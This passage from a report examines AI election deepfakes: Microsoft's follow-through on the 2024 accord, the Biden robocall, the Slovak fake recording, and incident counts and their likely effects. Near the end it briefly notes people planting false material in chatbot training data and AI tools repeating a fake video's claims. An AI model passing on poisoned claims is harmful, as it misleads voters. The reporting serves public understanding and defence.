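In May 2024 Warner wrote to the then 26 signatories to ask what they had done. Microsoft (2024) answered in a detailed letter signed by Hutson. The letter and the Brennan Center's later review can be compared with what Smith had promised in February.

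Microsoft opened its reporting page on the day of the announcement. Candidates could use it to report deepfakes of themselves, and other users could report false voting information. Smith had said the page would help detect deepfakes around the world, but according to Hutson's letter it covered only content on Microsoft's own platforms. The Russian fakes that MTAC described in 2024 spread mainly on X, Telegram and YouTube, where Microsoft could not remove anything.

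Microsoft also offered its tool for signing content with provenance credentials to campaigns in the United States and the European Union, election authorities and selected news organisations. Truepic, another signatory, supplied software for taking authenticated pictures on a phone. Anyone could use a public tool to check a file for credentials, and LinkedIn began to label images and videos that carried them. The letter includes no figures on how many campaigns signed their content.

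Smith had promised to act quickly to remove deceptive election content from LinkedIn, Microsoft's gaming network and other services, to publish a policy and to create an appeals process. Microsoft adopted a policy that expressly bans such content. It also promised a new annual transparency report with data on how it applied its rules. The Brennan Center found no mention of removal reports, or of any published report on deceptive election content, in Microsoft's accounts of its progress. Without such figures, outsiders cannot tell how many fakes LinkedIn removed, if any.

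Hutson expected nearly a thousand people to attend Microsoft's training sessions for parties and campaigns by the US election. By September 2024 the company was reporting about 4,700 participants in 150 sessions, according to the Brennan Center (2025). Its awareness campaigns, including "Check. Recheck. Vote." in all 27 EU countries, had produced 350 million impressions outside the United States, though that figure does not show whether anyone became better at recognising fakes.

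Microsoft's record on sharing information is weaker. Smith had said the company would tell the rest of the industry what it learned about the deepfakes it detected. When Warner asked whether it would join a common database of harmful content, Microsoft described existing databases for child abuse and terrorist material, and its help for victims of intimate images shared without consent. It did not commit to a database for election fakes. It had also given data, staff and detection software to TrueMedia, a non-profit that offered journalists and officials free tools for checking media. TrueMedia closed in January 2025, after saying it would make its technology open source.

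### How outsiders judged the signatories

Warner published the replies in August 2024. In *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies on Efforts to Crack Down* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2024), he credited the companies with clear policies but found "a very concerning lack of specificity and resourcing" in their enforcement. Microsoft was among the few that had given victims of impersonation a clear way to report it. With the election less than 100 days away, Warner was most worried that the companies had no robust, standard way to share information about fakes. Gen, Inflection, NetApp and Nota had not replied.

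The Brennan Center's February 2025 review covered three chances to report: Warner's letter, an update on the accord's website in September 2024 and the center's own request that December. Microsoft was one of only six signatories to use all three. The reviewers judged that it had met six of the eight commitments and partly met the one on transparency. They failed it on assessing its models because it had not mentioned evaluating the risk that they would produce deceptive election content. Assessment was one of the two steps meant to make fakes harder to produce, and only Microsoft and its partners could assess Microsoft's models.

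These ratings are generous. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) explains that the reviewers accepted each company's claims without checking them, and that the overall score used the best of the three ratings for each commitment. A company therefore "met" a commitment if it had described relevant actions in enough detail at least once. Based on its December reply alone, Microsoft would have met two commitments.

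The method could also be harsh. LinkedIn met only two commitments and failed five, partly because Microsoft responded on behalf of its subsidiaries and the reviewers counted only the passages that mentioned LinkedIn by name. The ratings are better evidence of how openly companies reported than of how well they protected voters.

### After 2024

The signatories do not appear to have renewed or replaced the accord. The Munich Security Conference arranged a discussion in Rio de Janeiro in November 2024 and a round table in Munich in February 2025, but lists no new commitments from either. Microsoft continued some of the work alone. In *Canada is Heading into a Federal Election* (2025), it offered the communications hub to election officials and parties, and security training to campaigns.

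In early 2026 Dave Leichtman, Microsoft's senior director of global elections, described the company's remaining election work on the Observations podcast *Tech and Democracy*. He was the only person on his team of about seven who worked solely on elections. He said that during an election Microsoft loads the official list of candidates into its systems and blocks its AI tools from generating their likenesses, a safeguard more specific than anything in the accord. At other times it may allow fakes of politicians to protect free speech, including satire. Leichtman expected Microsoft to restate its election commitments that year, as it had in every previous cycle.

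By June it did not appear to have done so. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) found separate plans from those three companies and from Meta, but no updated information from Microsoft. OpenAI was adding C2PA metadata and watermarks to the media its tools generated, but warned that a determined person could remove them.

Warner had tried to revive the joint effort in March. He called voluntary efforts such as the 2024 accord, together with state laws, "some of the only meaningful interventions" available before the midterms (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media*, 2026). He wrote to 17 companies, including Microsoft and several non-signatories, such as Midjourney and Canva. His requests included channels for sharing information about fakes and public databases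 of media that broke platforms' rules, so the weakness that had worried him most in 2024 remained. On 20 October, two weeks before the vote, senior Democrats were warning technology companies about "backsliding" on election security (DiMolfetta, *Democrats warn tech firms of election security 'backsliding' ahead of midterms*, 2026).

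## How many election deepfakes appeared in 2024 and what they did

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation "the most severe short-term risk the world faces" and warned that AI was amplifying it. The same month Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, predicted that a deepfake incident in Slovakia "will likely soon occur in many more countries around the world". MIT Technology Review's *AI's impact on elections is being overblown* quotes another forecast, of a "tech-enabled Armageddon". By contrast, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had argued in 2023, when Meta released its language model LLaMA, that the release would not set off a tidal wave of misinformation.

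Researchers have since counted the fakes reasonably well and have patchy figures on their audiences, but they know very little about whether the fakes changed anyone's beliefs or vote. Two well-documented cases show why.

### The Biden robocall

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, was behind the best-known election deepfake of 2024, a phone message to New Hampshire voters in President Biden's voice. According to the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) of the FCC, the US communications regulator, Kramer emailed a script on 20 January to a New Orleans street magician he knew, who turned it into speech the same day with ElevenLabs software. Kramer's father paid the magician $150 on his behalf. PolitiFact reported that the magician said the job had taken 20 minutes and cost $1.

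The cloned voice accused Republicans of trying to draw Democrats into their primary and called this "a bunch of malarkey", using a favourite word of Biden's. It told listeners to "save your vote for the November election", implying that they could not vote in both. The caller ID showed the household number of a former state Democratic chair, who was leading a campaign to write in Biden's name because he was not on the ballot. Kramer wanted a local number because people are more likely to answer one, and he found this one in campaign finance filings.

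Kramer's contractor placed 9,581 calls on the evening of 21 January, two days before the primary. Kramer had asked for about 25,000. His instructions covered both answering machines and live pickups, so the number of calls does not show how many people listened.

On 8 February the FCC confirmed that its existing restrictions on artificial voices in automated calls also cover AI-generated voices. In September it fined Kramer $6 million for falsifying the caller ID, an offence that does not depend on a call's content. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, settled for $1 million.

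In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of 11 charges of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate, according to Ramer's *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*. Kramer testified that he had wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI. His defence argued that the voter suppression law did not apply because the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned the primary. It also argued that he had not impersonated a candidate, because Biden had not declared himself a candidate in New Hampshire and the message did not give his name.

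But Kramer lost a civil suit. In November 2025 a federal court ruled that he had violated the Voting Rights Act and three other laws, according to the League of Women Voters, one of the plaintiffs. The court ruled by default because Kramer never appeared. The judge ordered him to pay $7,500 to each of three voters, The Laconia Daily Sun reported, and permanently barred him from making similar calls. Kramer had already said he would not pay the FCC, and Insurance Journal (2025) reported that he planned to defy the court as well.

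None of these proceedings measured how many voters stayed at home. Kramer told a reporter that he had not suppressed turnout, pointing out that Biden won easily as a write-in candidate (Fortune, 2024), but a candidate can win easily even if some supporters stay away. The possible damage was limited because the message could have directly misled only the people who heard it on those 9,581 calls. Most others learned of it from news reports that called it a fake.

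### The Slovak recording

Newton was referring to a short video that appeared on 28 September 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election. (Microsoft's April 2024 report wrongly calls the election presidential.) In the video, voices resembling those of Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, and the journalist Monika Tódová discussed rigging the vote. It showed a still image, with subtitles because the sound was so poor.

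The journalist Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, traced how it spread that day:

- **Shortly after 10:00:** Someone created the video file.
- **12:05:** Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister with pro-Kremlin views, forwarded the video on Telegram from a private account called "Gabika Ha". It drew over 13,000 views on his channel.
- **About 15:00:** Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posted it on Facebook, where his posts drew about 50,000 views. The police issued a warning about fake recordings an hour later.
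- **Shortly before 22:00:** Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP published their finding that the conversation was not authentic. Facebook flagged the video the same day.

The video had more than 100,000 views in total, according to AFP's fact-checker. Investigators could not trace it beyond the private account, so nobody has shown that a foreign state made it. But Russia's foreign intelligence service accused the United States that day of manipulating the election in favour of Šimečka's party, a claim similar to the one in the fake. The head of the Slovak interior ministry's centre for combating hybrid threats said he could not prove a connection.

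Šimečka lost to Robert Fico, who had promised to end military support for Ukraine. The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) stated as fact that the video had swung the vote. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues that the fake mobilised disenchanted voters, but calls its analysis speculative because little data was available.

The timing made an effect plausible because Slovak law restricts media discussion of the election in the last two days before the vote, which made a public rebuttal harder. But much of the argument for an effect rests on polls that had put Šimečka ahead. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) point out in *Beyond the deepfake hype* that distrustful Fico supporters were less willing to talk to pollsters, so the polls probably understated his vote. Exit polls are especially poor evidence of an effect because they record how people have just voted,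 so they should already have included any votes the fake had changed.

De Nadal and Jančárik also stress how receptive the public was. Before the election, only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government, and over half believed disinformation about election manipulation, so many viewers heard something they already suspected. The video may still have persuaded some of them to vote, but the view counts don't show who watched it or what they would otherwise have done.

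### What the counts measured

Most independent counts of AI use in the 2024 elections start from press reports, but they differ in what they include. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan judged whether the maker of each case in WIRED magazine's worldwide database had meant to deceive. They also cite a longer list by the German Marshall Fund, a think tank.

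The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific organisation based in Switzerland, looked for all reported political uses of generative AI in 50 countries for *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025). A panel of scientists vetted the cases. The German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP) searched 482 news articles about France.

The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of Britain's Alan Turing Institute, counted only viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British, French and European Parliament elections of mid-2024, as the IET and Europarabct reported.

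| Source | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and Narayanan | Cases in WIRED's worldwide database | 78, of which 39 were deceptive |
| German Marshall Fund | Deepfakes related to 2024 elections, listed since September 2023 | 133 |
| IPIE | Reported political uses in 50 countries | 215 |
| DGAP | Cases in France, January to 12 July 2024 | 14 |
| CETaS | Viral cases in the UK general election | 16 |
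| CETaS | Viral cases in the EU and French elections combined | 11 |

None of these is a full count of deepfakes. Reporters miss some cases, particularly in private messages, and the broader lists include uses that misled nobody. In California, for example, a candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to speak to voters. In *The good, the bad, and the obscure*, Gulbrandsen, Just and Peters (2026) combined two tracking projects and found uses that ranged from informing and campaigning to defaming and impersonating people.

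Definitions also explain why the counts can seem to conflict. IPIE found incidents in 80% of its countries. By May 2024, CETaS had found AI interference in only 19 of 112 national elections since January 2023, according to TechInformed. The two studies covered different periods, and CETaS looked for interference, while IPIE included ordinary campaigning.

IPIE (2025) has the most useful breakdown for judging foreign influence. Foreign actors produced 20% of the incidents, or about 43, and candidates and parties produced 25%. Another 46% had no known source, so the foreign share could be considerably larger. IPIE also found that 69% of incidents had a harmful role, but based this on how reports portrayed them. It acknowledged that AI's specific impact on an election remains hard to measure.

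A long list of incidents could therefore have had a small effect. A count gives equal weight to an image that hardly anyone saw and a call to thousands of homes. IPIE's 215 incidents average only about four per country, spread over whole national campaigns. The United States had more than most. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin reported that CETaS found "far higher" volumes of viral AI disinformation there than in the other elections it had studied, but still called them moderate.

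Meta and OpenAI could see activity that never reached the press. Writing for Meta, Clegg (2024) reported in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* that AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation its fact-checkers rated during major elections, including those in the United States, India and the EU. The figure doesn't measure how much AI content people saw, and it leaves out any that the fact-checkers failed to recognise.

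OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) describes four networks that had used its models for at least some election content. Only one, in Rwanda, dealt exclusively with an election. Most of the posts that OpenAI identified from the Rwandan and Iranian networks drew few or no likes, shares or comments. OpenAI placed all four networks in the second-lowest of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which rates the impact of covert campaigns. The deceptive activity in the report with the greatest reach on social media was a hoax about the use of AI. OpenAI could observe only its own models, so its findings don't cover groups that used other companies' tools.

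### Why the effect appeared small

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that propagandists struggle more with distribution and demand than with making fakes, even without AI. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated the cost of producing something similar without AI, for example by hiring a voice actor or a video editor, and it never exceeded a few hundred dollars. They argue that people seek out stories that fit their views and accept them even when they are crudely made, while opponents reject even a well-made fake. More material mostly competes for the attention of the same partisans.

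The popularity of cheapfakes supports this argument. The News Literacy Project, an American education group, found them seven times as often as AI-generated content in misinformation about the US election. In Bangladesh they were over 20 times as common as deepfakes. The cost estimates are less persuasive when applied to large volumes, because a few hundred dollars per video adds up to millions for ten thousand videos. Kapoor and Narayanan say their analysis of demand may apply best to close, polarised races in which the main parties are equally able to reach voters.

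De Nadal and Jančárik doubt that low demand protects every country. Much of the research showing that people see little misinformation comes from a limited range of countries and can miss what circulates on apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp. In Slovakia, politicians themselves spread the fake. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) gives another reason there were fewer deceptive deepfakes than expected. Influencers and political consultants often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote someone, because deception carried legal and reputational risks.

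Technology companies give more credit to their defences. Clegg wrote that Meta's existing policies had been sufficient, and that the company had rejected 590,000 requests to its image generator for pictures of five leading US politicians in the month before the election. OpenAI cut off a network it called A2Z shortly before the European Parliament elections, and the accounts it had identified did not post during the EU, British and French election periods. It also stopped an Israeli company's comments on India's election within 24 hours.

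The A2Z case is good evidence that a company can interrupt a campaign. The refused requests are much weaker evidence, because nobody knows how many users meant to deceive anyone or how many went to another image generator. Meta reported that fictitious Russian videos about the US election appeared on X and Telegram rather than on its apps, which suggests that some propagandists went elsewhere. In Slovakia, fact-checkers and police responded within hours, yet the video drew over 100,000 views, and Marček's post was still up more than a month later. There is also no comparable election without defences to show how much difference they made.

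Deepfakes may also have done harm that counts of election incidents don't capture. Stockwell, in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, told a British parliamentary committee in January 2025 that some voters were unsure whether the election material they saw was real. Several female politicians targeted by deepfake pornography described their distress, and Stockwell warned that such material could deter women from standing. People also accused a real candidate of being AI-generated because his profile picture looked edited, and he received online abuse.

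The Slovak video harmed Tódová whether or not it changed a vote. The International Press Institute reported that press freedom groups considered it one of the first cases in the EU of AI being used to fake a journalist's likeness. These examples show that individuals suffered, but not how often this happened or how much trust in elections declined.

### What the studies can't rule out

The IET reported that AI fakes "did not meaningfully impact" the European results. Stockwell, writing for CETaS, more cautiously found "no conclusive evidence" of a meaningful impact on election results in 2024, and attributed this mainly to the small volume of AI content and to audiences who often already agreed with it.

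To show that votes had not changed, researchers would need to compare people who saw a fake with otherwise similar people who did not. They rarely know who saw one, and the ballot is secret. They also can't simply compare the votes of people who saw a fake with everyone else's, because people who followed a pro-Kremlin Telegram channel, for example, differed from other voters before the fake appeared. Opinion polls have margins of error of several percentage points, so they would miss a shift of a few thousand votes.

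The evidence makes it unlikely that the fakes with measurably small audiences had a large direct effect. Local elections are a bigger concern. Stockwell noted that voters in these elections may be more open-minded about the candidates, and that fewer fact-checkers and security officials are watching.

### Elections since 2024

Better tools have made fakes more convincing and harder to debunk. *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025) examines how people misused AI in the 2025 elections. It covers more sophisticated disinformation, financial scams, and attempts to reduce turnout, which was also the aim of the message in Kramer's robocall. According to the study, some political parties made the problem worse, as did people who planted false material in the data that chatbots use.

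Meanwhile, some defences have weakened. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, pointed to looser content moderation on major platforms and the removal of fact-checkers from Facebook and Instagram. If those defences helped in 2024, that year is a less reliable guide to later elections. The Munich Security Conference expected the risks to grow, partly because AI tools were becoming more persuasive.

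The deepfaked celebrities and the Talarico video from the US midterms of 3 November 2026 suggest that propagandists may now be using AI for work they used to hire actors to do. These cases do not establish that the new fakes persuade more voters.

The Talarico case weakens Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that AI makes misinformation cheaper to produce but not to distribute. The AI tools that repeated the video's claims distributed them at no cost to its maker, possibly to people who would not otherwise have seen it.
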